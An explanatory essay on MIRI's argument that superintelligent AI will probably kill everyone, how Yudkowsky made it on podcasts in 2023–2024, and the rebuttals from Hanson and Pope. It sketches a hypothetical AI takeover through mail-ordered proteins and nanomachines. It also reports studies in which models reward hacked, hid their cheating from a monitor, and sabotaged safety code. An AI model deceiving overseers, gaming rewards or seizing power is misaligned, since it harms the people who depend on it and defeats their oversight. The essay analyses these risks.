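# Podcasts and public debates on MIRI's case that AI will probably kill everyone, 2023–2024

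## What is MIRI's high-doom case, and how did it reach podcasts?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its mission, according to MIRI (2024), is to address the gravest hazards of smarter-than-human AI. Its best-known representative is its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since 2001 and is one of the founders of the field, according to his TIME author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In 2023 and 2024 he argued MIRI's position on a series of long podcasts and in live debates. The first was Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a February 2023 episode of a show that normally covers cryptocurrency.

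MIRI's high-doom case is that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly end in human extinction. The claim is about a future machine, and Yudkowsky does not think today's chatbots are about to kill anyone. He thinks a safe superintelligence is possible, but that nobody knows how to build one and that the first serious failure would leave no survivors to learn from it.

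### The vocabulary

Speakers in these conversations share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A superintelligence, on Yudkowsky's definition, outperforms every human, and humanity as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. A machine that designed better drugs than the entire pharmaceutical industry but could not draft a decent contract would not qualify. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, usually through AI improving itself. For example, a system might match a good programmer in January and rewrite its own code, with the new version rewriting it better still, until by February no human team could follow the work.

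Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent rather than writing their behaviour line by line. This method repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce its error. If the network predicts "dog" where the text has "cat", the method shifts each number slightly to make "cat" likelier next time, and it repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A customer-service bot is misaligned if it learns to close hard tickets unanswered because closed tickets score well. The evolution analogy is an argument about why misalignment might happen on a grand scale. According to this argument, natural selection shaped humans for genetic fitness, yet humans use contraception, so training will likewise produce AIs that do not pursue their training objective.

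The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, reversing the scoring in a chess engine produces a program that finds the worst move as reliably as the original found the best. Instrumental convergence is the related idea that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone unplugs it.

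P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term spread widely in 2023. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls that Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the people in the room for their P(doom). A crux is a point of disagreement on which a change of mind would also change a person's conclusion. If a friend refuses to come on a picnic only because she expects rain, the forecast is her crux, and arguing about the food won't persuade her to come.

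### The written case before 2023

Until 2023, anyone who wanted to learn the argument had to read a great deal. The oldest source was the Sequences, a very long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s, mostly about how to reason well and only partly about AI. He wrote them when MIRI was focused on building communities concerned with clear thinking and threats to human survival, from roughly 2006 to 2012. Sympathetic readers regard the essays highly, but with some reservations. One commenter on the 2024 strategy statement ranked them among the great philosophical texts of the century, but added that they got some key commitments wrong and that MIRI might now be too attached to those commitments to notice.

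The dialogues followed in 2021. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) names the participants as Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares from MIRI, and Richard Ngo, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah from outside it. The outsiders all took the danger seriously already, but they disputed how likely catastrophe was and why. The dialogues are therefore valuable to specialists but a poor starting point for anyone else.

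*AGI ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June that year, came closest to a complete statement of the case. It gives some forty numbered reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. In the first part, Yudkowsky argues that humanity has to solve the alignment problem on the first critical try, and within a time limit because weaker and weaker actors will become able to build dangerous AI. In the second and longest part, he gives reasons why current training methods will not produce an aligned system and why researchers cannot check whether they have one. In the third, he criticizes the field of AI safety.

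Two remarks in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* are relevant to nearly every later dispute about the podcasts. First, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some world-changing task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He disowned in writing the demands that some critics accuse him of making, for mathematical proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values. Second, he writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks they lack both that knowledge and the chance to fail and try again.

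The list does not work well as an introduction, though, as Yudkowsky more or less admits. He calls it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and says he published it because he had repeatedly failed to write a better one. He also tells readers to look for a different introduction if they don't already know about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, or don't see why they are true. Others tried to make the argument more accessible. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* offers ten simpler points, on the grounds that the original is long and focuses on open technical problems, and *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* reorganizes the list for quick reference.

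He says he kept failing because people arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive, and each wants their own objection dealt with first. No fixed order of points can satisfy them all, but in a conversation the host can, at least in principle, raise the objection that bothers them and get an answer. This is probably the best reason for thinking that the case suited podcasts. The drawback is that the host's questions determine the order of the argument.

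### Why MIRI turned to the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided that this assumption was flatly wrong, and around 2003 the institute moved to alignment. It concentrated on the mathematical theory of agents from 2013, and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last push had "largely failed". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, MIRI had spent two years looking for a plan it believed in.

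MIRI adopted its publicity strategy after an interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, went better than anyone at MIRI had expected. Its strategy statement gives three reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. Senior AI scientists, especially Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to speak publicly about extinction. The public was also more receptive than MIRI had assumed, and the statement cites the response to the Bankless interview as one of two examples.

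The other example was an article Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023. In it he explained why he had not signed an open letter, released that day, that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the letter asked for too little, and proposed instead an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries, a falling cap on the computing power anyone may use for training, and tracking of every specialised chip sold. He also wrote that countries that agreed to these limits should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

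Much of the discussion was about that last part. Within two days he had added two notes. In the first he argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate should say what enforcement could involve. In the second he denied proposing the use of nuclear weapons and said he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate against a conventional strike. He is right about the text, because the original sentence is about accepting a risk, and only a careless reader would take it as a plan for a first strike. But an article that needs two clarifications in two days has a problem with its audience, and even friendly readers said so. The article was also posted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), where a commenter objected to a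 prominent member of the community calling for pre-emptive strikes on nuclear powers.

According to MIRI, the article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week, and another commenter on the forum copy reported that it came up at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do what he asked. In the second note, he says he expects everyone to die and wrote the proposal in case many people one day decided otherwise.

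By early 2024 this had become policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority, ahead of research. MIRI changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had gained a little hope that governments might agree to stop. It also felt some urgency. When it polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median guess was that AGI was nine years away.

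Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the footnotes of MIRI's statement, arguing that technical work aimed at government advisers and the AI companies would do more good than philosophical argument aimed at the public. A reader commenting on the post warned that if MIRI becomes known for claiming that alignment is very hard, and the next few years bring progress, or something outsiders can't tell from progress, it may lose the credibility to say anything else. Someone who apparently works at MIRI replied that MIRI makes the claim because it believes it, and that people should trust MIRI less if the claim turns out to be wrong. That is a respectable answer, but it accepts that MIRI could lose credibility.

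MIRI's communications strategy, published in May 2024, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they listen to, and then the general public. Several people had told Gretta Duleba, who ran communications, to be more diplomatic. She refused, arguing that other organisations already offered a softened message and that a request this large would fail unless people heard the blunt version.

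Podcasts have a modest role in this plan. Duleba sorts output into "rock", which stays useful for years, such as books and websites, and "wave", which follows the news. Podcasts are "wave". A listener hears about the danger for the first time, gets curious, and looks for "rock" to learn more. In 2024 much of that lasting material did not exist yet. The new website was unfinished, and the short book for general readers did not come out until 2025. The show notes for Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023) put "AGI Ruin" first among the resources mentioned, so listeners who followed the first link found a list not meant for beginners.

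Duleba also wants to keep technical audiences because, she writes, only they can properly test MIRI's arguments. The debates can therefore also be judged by how well they test those arguments. An interview could make a stranger curious and still test them poorly. MIRI concedes that it is hard to measure how well each channel works and that it is trying a bit of everything.

### The appearances

Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that media demand for Yudkowsky exceeded what MIRI could supply in 2023 and fell somewhat the year after. The table covers the six conversations that produced most of the commentary. Yudkowsky also gave a short TED talk in 2023, and in 2024 he appeared on PBS News Hour and on a panel with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

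Few audience figures are available. A copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views, and Glasp's *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), a page on a site that summarises videos, gives 1.8 million for the Fridman interview. Neither count is dated, so they indicate relative reach only roughly. A view also doesn't mean that someone watched to the end. This is a concern for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI will kill us, aligning LLMs, nature of intelligence* (2023), where the host directs impatient listeners to a stretch of about seventy minutes that starts more than two and a half hours in.

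| Date | Host or opponent | Length | Format | YouTube views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2023 | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, Bankless | 98 min (audio), 109 min (video) | Interview by newcomers to the subject | 294,537 (date of count unknown) |
| 30 March 2023 | Lex Fridman, Lex Fridman Podcast | 202 min | Interview | 1.8 million (date of count unknown) |
| 6 April 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast | 4 h 3 min | Interview built on the host's objections | No reliable count |
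| Spring 2023 | Russ Roberts, EconTalk | – | Interview by an economist | No reliable count |
| 15 August 2023 | George Hotz, programmer and entrepreneur | About 90 min | Live debate | No reliable count |
| 11 November 2024 | Stephen Wolfram, physicist and computer scientist | 4 h 18 min | Open-ended conversation on Machine Learning Street Talk | No reliable count |

Yudkowsky appears in all six conversations in the table, and MIRI regards this reliance on him as a weakness. Its communications strategy says that the institute is short of his time, energy and endurance, and that it would invest heavily in another spokesperson if it found the right one. Bourgon has also spoken for MIRI. A commenter on the strategy statement, which MIRI posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, praised him as grounded and reasonable on the podcast Politico Tech and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky towards the same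 manner. This is one sympathetic listener's opinion, but it separates MIRI's case from Yudkowsky, which the six conversations cannot do.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, often comes up alongside Yudkowsky because he held related views and defended them in similar debates. He is an ally but has never been a MIRI spokesman. They also disagreed on tactics, and Leahy signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky declined to sign.

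## What did Yudkowsky argue on Bankless, and how did the hosts respond?

Bankless hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman had planned a general episode on AI that would end with what it meant for cryptocurrency. They started with ChatGPT, then about three months old, and Yudkowsky told them the danger from ChatGPT itself was zero. A little later, Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that they mostly wouldn't, because they would be dead. Adams laughed and said "What?" By the last part of the interview, the hosts had dropped their questions about crypto because, as Adams put it, the whole topic now felt pointless.

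The hosts recorded the introduction after the interview, so it includes their reactions. Adams warned people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute Yudkowsky but didn't know enough to disagree with him. He also criticised himself for often asking several questions at once, and felt that Yudkowsky's bluntness had caught both hosts unprepared. Hoffman was calmer and said that he tends to shrug such things off. Adams had already read some of Yudkowsky's writing and heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, and he noticed how much bleaker Yudkowsky had become since then.

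Yudkowsky said he had time for podcasts because he was on a sabbatical, burned out after twenty years. He had no campaign in mind and called the appearance an experiment. He expected it to do more harm than good because listeners would come away with bad ideas that they thought were clever. He also said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. Five weeks later he wrote in TIME asking governments for a worldwide halt, although he didn't expect to get it.

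Volunteers on LessWrong posted a transcript of the interview, *Full Transcript*, because the episode was getting so much attention and some people prefer reading to listening. Another volunteer, not a native English speaker, transcribed the follow-up Q&A and spent more than eight hours fixing the software's mistakes. Transcription was difficult because Yudkowsky talks fast, the audio had gaps, and the subject is full of unfamiliar names. In one passage he praises a researcher for studying the insides of neural networks, and the first version had question marks in place of the name Chris Olah. In another, "escape" was probably a mistake for something about capabilities. About two weeks after the broadcast, Rob Bensinger of MIRI published corrected versions of both texts, explaining that the earlier ones contained many important errors. Critics needed a reliable text because they were about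 to argue with Yudkowsky sentence by sentence, but even the corrected one has a few words marked as uncertain.

### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky never laid out the argument in order. The hosts' questions drew it out in pieces. Put in sequence, it has six premises:

1. A superintelligence would choose better actions than humanity in every field. Yudkowsky illustrated this by analogy with chess programs and market prices.
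2. AI could pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. He supported this with the history of computer Go.
3. Nobody knows how to train a system so that it ends up with goals its makers chose. His main support was the evolution analogy.
4. A superintelligence whose goals leave people out would kill them, because it has other uses for the matter they are made of. He argued for this from the earlier premises, and asserted that the AI would have the means.
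5. Engineers usually learn to solve a hard problem by failing at it, and in this case the first serious failure kills everyone. He illustrated this by analogy.
6. Researchers who are less worried have not yet run into the difficulties. He mostly asserted this.

He concluded from these that the first superintelligence anyone builds will kill everyone, unless he is wrong about something in a way that makes the problem easier. He compared hoping for such an error to hoping that a first-time rocket builder's mistake will make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel.

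**Superintelligence.** Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to an audience of investors through the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. An uncle with a long story about why Microsoft shares are too cheap is almost certainly wrong, because if he were right, hedge funds would have bought them already. The price is "efficient relative to you", meaning you can't expect to improve on it. The the chess program Stockfish chooses moves that are efficient relative to human players in the same way. Its move may not be perfect, but a human who plays a different one will do worse. A superintelligence would have this advantage over all of humanity, on every question.

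Yudkowsky also used the chess example to answer Hoffman, who suggested that nobody can know what happens after AI surpasses us. Yudkowsky said he can't predict Stockfish's next move but can predict that it will win. This reply is good but incomplete. We can predict the win because we know Stockfish's goal, whereas Yudkowsky says nobody will know a superintelligence's goal. His forecast therefore also depends on the claim that almost any goal it might have would be better served with people gone.

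Yudkowsky used Go, a board game long thought too subtle for computers, to argue that AI could improve quickly. Go programs became competitive with professionals and about a year later beat the world champion. A year after that, the AI company DeepMind built a program that taught itself the game in three days, without records of human games. Yudkowsky recalled the writer Gwern's remark that this program had been equal to a human player for about half an hour. None of these programs could rewrite itself, so a system that can do AI research might improve even faster. If the first such system improves slowly, he expects companies to build another that improves quickly.

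This is the only point where he cited the record of actual AI systems at any length. But Go is a favourable case, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for the outside world. A company testing a drug, by contrast, has to wait to see how patients respond. Neither host asked how much of the speed would carry over to work like that.

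Yudkowsky was much less definite about when this would happen. He said it could take three years or fifteen, but he couldn't see it taking fifty without some giant catastrophe. He pointed out that Enrico Fermi, two years before building the first reactor, had said nuclear chain reactions were fifty years away, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky's one specific prediction about timing was that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people. If he is right, there will be no medium-sized disaster to frighten governments into acting.

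Yudkowsky told the hosts that some possible minds are kinder than any human, but that nobody knows how to pick one out. To show that the difficulty doesn't come from the subtlety of human ethics, he proposed a task that involves no ethics: make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. The goal is simple, but it requires technology that nobody has, so only a powerful AI could achieve it. He doesn't think researchers could get a system to do even that safely.

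Apart from the evolution analogy, which Quintin Pope later disputed at length, Yudkowsky mainly put the burden of proof on the other side. He said no known law guarantees that a process which selects for one simple thing will produce a mind that wants that thing. This is true, but it shows only that training *could* go wrong. The argument that doom is very likely requires training to go wrong almost every time, and the interview contains much less support for that.

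Adams asked why the AI would hate us. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't, but it would have other uses for our atoms. If everyone is still alive, there is some other arrangement of the same matter that the AI would prefer, and an AI better than us at everything can bring it about. By this reasoning, expecting survivors is like expecting the chess engine Stockfish to blunder. The argument holds if the AI wants something it can always make more of with more matter. It is weaker if the AI has modest wants, or even a slight wish to leave people alone, a possibility that a listener came close to raising in the Q&A.

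He also described how an AI might kill everyone. The AI emails a laboratory that makes proteins to order and pays an unsuspecting person to mix what arrives in the post. The mixture builds microscopic machines out of a diamond-like material, which multiply using air and sunlight, and a few days later everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Yudkowsky treats this scenario as a minimum, reasoning that if he can think of it, a superintelligence can think of something at least as good. But thinking of a weapon is much easier than making one that works, and he said nothing in the interview to show that this one would work.

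Yudkowsky believes people would solve alignment if they had fifty years and unlimited retries, but that they won't get a second try. He thinks every science starts with cheerful beginners who become experts by failing. In the mid-1950s, the founders of AI hoped that ten researchers could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. It took about seventy years instead, and nobody died because of the delay.

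To explain what is different now, Yudkowsky asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of laundry detergent. Piles of detergent produce gold until one gets too large and ignites the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate how large is too large, and the companies collecting the gold laugh at the idea. The analogy is a memorable illustration of why competing companies wouldn't stop in time, but it gives no reason to believe that there is a fatal size.

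Adams asked whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus among experts and whether he could make the strongest case for those who disagree. Yudkowsky said it wasn't the consensus, and he didn't make that case. He said that eminent scientists mock the danger without engaging with the arguments, and gave the AI researcher François Chollet as an example. He thought better-informed critics lack "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a clever opponent could break a system. He compared them to people who set out to write a secure operating system while doubting that security is hard.

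This would explain the critics' mistake if they are mistaken, but it isn't evidence that they are. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, only near the end, when Adams asked for a second opinion. He said Christiano disagrees with him and has a coherent technical view, but he didn't describe that view or give Christiano's reasons for it.

### What the hosts asked and what they missed

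The hosts did better than Adams's apology suggests. Adams asked several sensible questions on behalf of "the 10-year-old in me". He asked whether we could build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to build a good one, so the first very powerful AI will be a bad one with no opponents. Adams also asked whether everyone could agree to be careful, as countries have been with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said that this was far harder, partly because the heads of the leading labs seemed openly contemptuous of the problem, and partly because no scientist could show a politician exactly where the danger begins.

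However, the hosts missed some obvious follow-ups. Adams began by saying that ChatGPT seemed friendly and had written him a sweet poem. Neither host later asked whether this was evidence that training can produce decent behaviour, or, if not, why not. Yudkowsky volunteered that he had not foreseen ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion, or AIs that beat humans in rap battles. Adams joked that this was a nice send-off. He could have asked why Yudkowsky was so sure of the outcome when earlier developments in AI had surprised him so often.

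The hosts also didn't ask Yudkowsky for a probability, or what observation would lower it. They didn't ask why a single AI would get so far ahead when several companies were working on the same technology with similar methods, an objection Robin Hanson had been making for fifteen years. Yudkowsky brought up his old argument with Hanson himself while listing people who disagree with him, and said that events had turned out even further to his side than he had predicted. The hosts did not challenge this claim.

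Yudkowsky's manner probably made such questions harder to ask. The writer Hanania admits in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the episode took him aback. He finds Yudkowsky's "arrogant doomerism" charming and thinks it helps explain his success, and he says Yudkowsky sounded exasperated at having to explain it all again. It is harder to ask a guest about evidence from board games when he has just said that everyone will die and seems tired of saying it.

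### The debrief and the listeners' questions

After each episode, the hosts record a conversation that is normally for paying subscribers. They released this one free the next day as Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), which runs for 31 minutes. In it they discussed why a superintelligence wouldn't just leave Earth and ignore us, which came up again when Yudkowsky returned to take the audience's questions.

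Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could spare us if it wanted to, but it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by using up the Earth's accessible energy as it left. He conceded that it would spare us if it cared about us even a tiny bit. But he thinks making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for one minute a day still needs all of Windows 11. The comparison works if caring about people is a single complicated program that someone has to write in full. It is less convincing if an AI can pick up crude, partial sympathies from its training, as people seem to pick up an uneven concern for animals. Yudkowsky himself brought up people's concern for animals when Adams asked whether AIs might live alongside us as we live alongside other animals, and he attributed it to the particulars of human evolution. He also said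 that we keep cows because they can turn grass into meat and we can't yet build anything better, which a superintelligence could.

A listener objected that an AI would need human hands to do anything in the physical world. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a civilisation of a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking ten thousand times faster than people and connected to the internet. He said they would hire humans at first, then build something faster, and he referred listeners to Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for how. Hoffman pointed out that this relies on technology that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that this was the point, since humans also had to invent the things that set them apart from chimpanzees. Neither of them asked how many failed experiments the inventing would take, though even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments.

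Adams mentioned that some people had dismissed the episode as one more prophecy of doom, like the ones about nuclear war. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule, which estimates how likely an event is from a count of past cases alone. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance of it happening next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If nuclear weapons count as one failed prophecy, the estimate for AI is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one third. He offered this as an upper limit for someone who knows nothing about either technology, and said that adding more failed prophecies would lower it. He said a better estimate requires studying how the technology works instead of the psychology of the people talking about it. He is right, and the same point applies to his own diagnosis of optimistic researchers.

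The best question came from Adams, who asked whether a reasonably intelligent AI, perhaps one just short of superintelligence, could tell us how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would know the solution but would tell us only if it wanted to, and making it want to *is* the alignment problem. He also said that alignment is a bad problem to give even a helpful AI, because it involves human psychology, hostile users and other AIs, and people have no good way to check the result. A claim that some future mind will be safe is much harder to test than an engineering claim about the strength of sapphire, and the AI might be lying.

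The point about checking is strong, but the first answer addresses an easier question than the one Adams asked, which was about a system short of superintelligence. Such a system might be useful for research but too weak to deceive its users for long, or to gain much by it. The exchange did not address whether it could help enough before anyone built something more dangerous, which is a crux of the disagreement.

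Hoffman also suggested that AIs might absorb human values because they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky saw a little hope in this. He agreed that such an AI would understand a good deal about people, but he knew of no way to find the part of its knowledge that corresponds to morality and make that part determine its decisions.

### Robin Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky had named Hanson as someone who would probably be happy to argue the other side, so Bankless invited him on. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had debated Yudkowsky since 2008. His episode went out to subscribers on 15 April 2023 as Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), and to everyone two days later as Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). Despite the title, Hanson was answering the position he remembered from their older debate rather than Yudkowsky's interview,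 which one of the hosts mentioned on air that he hadn't had a chance to hear.

Hanson retold the story step by step and counted its assumptions. A company builds an AI and monitors it. Someone gives it the task of improving itself, which people have tried before without much success. It discovers an improvement much bigger than inventions usually are, one that helps with nearly every kind of task and keeps producing gains, perhaps until the system is ten billion times better. It overtakes all the world's other AIs combined, and its owners don't notice until it can hide from them or resist them. At some point it stops being a tool and becomes an agent with its own plans, and its goals drift until they have no place for people. Hanson finds each of these assumptions unlikely and the combination very unlikely.

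He gave reasons for several of his doubts. He argued that the runaway system would start out no stronger than its rivals, so if its owners caught the problem early, they could turn thousands of other AIs against it. He also expected most AIs to do narrow jobs. A program that plans car routes might become superhuman at it and still have no reason to form ambitions about the world. And he expected companies to build AIs to fill jobs that humans do now, such as lawyer or housekeeper, which would push the AIs to act like humans.

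His most original argument was about retired people. Workers could band together, kill the retired and take their savings. They don't, because the same laws protect everyone else's property and each survivor would wonder who was next, not because pensioners are dangerous. Millions of competing AIs would also need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and humans could live on their savings under those laws. On this view, Yudkowsky's story is frightening because it has only one AI, with no rivals and no internal conflict.

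Hanson was partly right about Yudkowsky's position. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate, quotes Yudkowsky's written definition of foom, in which he expects a fast and *local* jump in ability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one system far smarter than anything around it. Hanson can reasonably ask why the jump should be local, and on Bankless Yudkowsky said little to justify that claim beyond the history of Go.

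Yudkowsky doesn't really rely on two of the other assumptions. One is that the owners fail to notice that their system is improving. In his detergent story, they know the pile is growing and keep adding to it because they want the gold. The other is that the AI's goals start out friendly and then change. He thinks the goals were never right and only looked right in the situations where the makers tested them. Without these two assumptions, the story depends on fewer coincidences than Hanson suggests. A commenter on Hanson's essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) made a related complaint, that many people who worry about AI have in mind slower scenarios without foom.

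The argument about retired people also has a gap. It holds only if AIs can't set up their own laws that exclude humans. European empires, for example, recognised one another's property while taking land from the people they colonised. Hanson admitted that a violent revolution was possible but thought it unlikely because such revolutions are rare in our world.

One of the hosts gave Hanson a good summary of Yudkowsky's worry about goals, saying that children begin as copies of their parents, whereas an AI has no such inheritance. Hanson replied that AIs will still resemble us more than they resemble most possible minds, and he pointed to language models, which learn by imitating people. Yudkowsky and Hanson never debated this on the show, but Yudkowsky's answer to Hoffman in the Q&A also applies to Hanson's point. He said that understanding human values is different from acting on them.

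Hanson expects our descendants, biological or artificial, to have values we might find repellent, as our ancestors might find ours, and he warned that a million years' worth of change could happen in a hundred years. He thought a war between humans and robots far more likely than a takeover by a single machine. Even so, he opposed the six-month pause that Yudkowsky had found too weak, and said he would oppose a worldwide ban on more powerful AI even if someone could enforce it. He drew a comparison with nuclear power, where, in his account, regulators kept raising the safety requirements until the technology could never become cheap.

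About 43 minutes into a conversation with Hanson, nearly two months after the Yudkowsky interview, one of the hosts said he still didn't understand why the AI in Yudkowsky's argument would suddenly destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had explained that step several times, referring to chess, atoms and cows, but the host had understood only the conclusion, which frightened him.

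## What did Quintin Pope's rebuttal say, and does it succeed?

One of the most detailed replies to the Bankless interview came from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) goes through the podcast in order, quoting Yudkowsky's claims and giving Pope's reasons for rejecting them. He posted it on LessWrong on 21 March, a month after the episode. He had noticed that optimists usually attacked the conclusion without addressing the arguments for it. He repeats Hanson's explanation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own vocabulary and outsiders don't bother to learn it, though Pope himself already knew the vocabulary.

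Pope also had his own view to defend, since he works on shard theory, a research programme about how human values form and how people might guide a similar process in AI. He argues only that Yudkowsky hasn't shown that current methods must fail, and on that he mostly succeeds. He doesn't offer a new method that solves the problems Yudkowsky raised. To support his 5% estimate, he needs positive evidence that alignment is easy, and his evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky fears.

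### Ice cream and the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's example on Bankless was ice cream. Our ancestors ate strawberries, honey and freshly killed gazelle, and natural selection gave them a taste for sugar, salt and fat. Then people invented ice cream, which fits that taste better than anything in the ancestral world. He fears that an AI will likewise pick up preferences that look right during training, and that once it has the power, it will make things that satisfy those preferences better than anything it encountered in training.

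Pope thinks the comparison is "completely wrong" because of how people come to like ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar and fat had more children, so selection favoured brains with circuits that reward eating them. When a child today eats ice cream, those circuits fire and she learns to want it again. She acquires the preference within her own lifetime, from eating ice cream itself rather than ancestral foods such as gazelle.

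To make the point general, he divides every learning system into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how the learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between brain cells) | Weights (the network's adjustable numbers) |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Activity of the brain cells | Activations (temporary numbers computed for each input) |

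Natural selection works almost entirely on the top level. It can adjust the genome, but it can't pass on what a person learned, so each generation has to learn it again. Gradient descent works directly on the middle level. Hunter-gatherers and modern city-dwellers therefore resemble two networks trained from scratch on different data, and it's no surprise that they want different things. A company that releases an AI uses a single set of weights in new situations, and Pope expects its behaviour to change much less. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no way to attach a reward to it, whereas an AI will presumably learn a concept of human values during training.

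Three weeks later, Pope (2023) repeated this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and added a second one, about the speed of progress. The essay won first prize in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the prize prompted a reply from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who expects current alignment techniques to fail on much more capable systems. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) granted that if each human is a fresh run on new data, this explains why we differ from our ancestors. But he argued that it also means a learner's goals depend heavily on its data, training conditions and abilities at the time. He didn't see why that should reassure anyone, since companies keep changing all three.

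Pope's account of ice cream has another gap. Natural selection favoured having children who survived, and the taste circuits are only a stand-in for that. Similarly, an AI company may want honest answers but pay people to rate answers by how much they like them. Pope explains the taste for ice cream without any mysterious drift in goals, but he moves the difficulty into the reward. He admits that developers often use reward functions that a machine has learned and whose exact shape they don't know. So the evolution analogy gives little support to the claim that training will nearly always produce alien goals. It still illustrates how a reward can fail to match its purpose, which researchers can study directly in AI systems.

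### "Don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions"

Pope's practical lesson from ice cream was that a child who never gets the reward never learns to seek out the ice cream, and that the same should be true of an AI. He said he wasn't calling this lesson easy to apply. But he thought people could do it with existing methods, while Yudkowsky had wondered on the podcast whether the field needed a different methodology altogether.

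Later research on reward hacking tests the advice. A system hacks its reward when it earns it in a way its makers didn't intend. For example, a coding model meant to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, about a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat while working out its answer. When they penalised it heavily for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without writing them down. Developers can withhold rewards only for bad actions they notice, and the penalty made the cheating harder to notice.

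Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project. After standard safety training, it behaved well in ordinary chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

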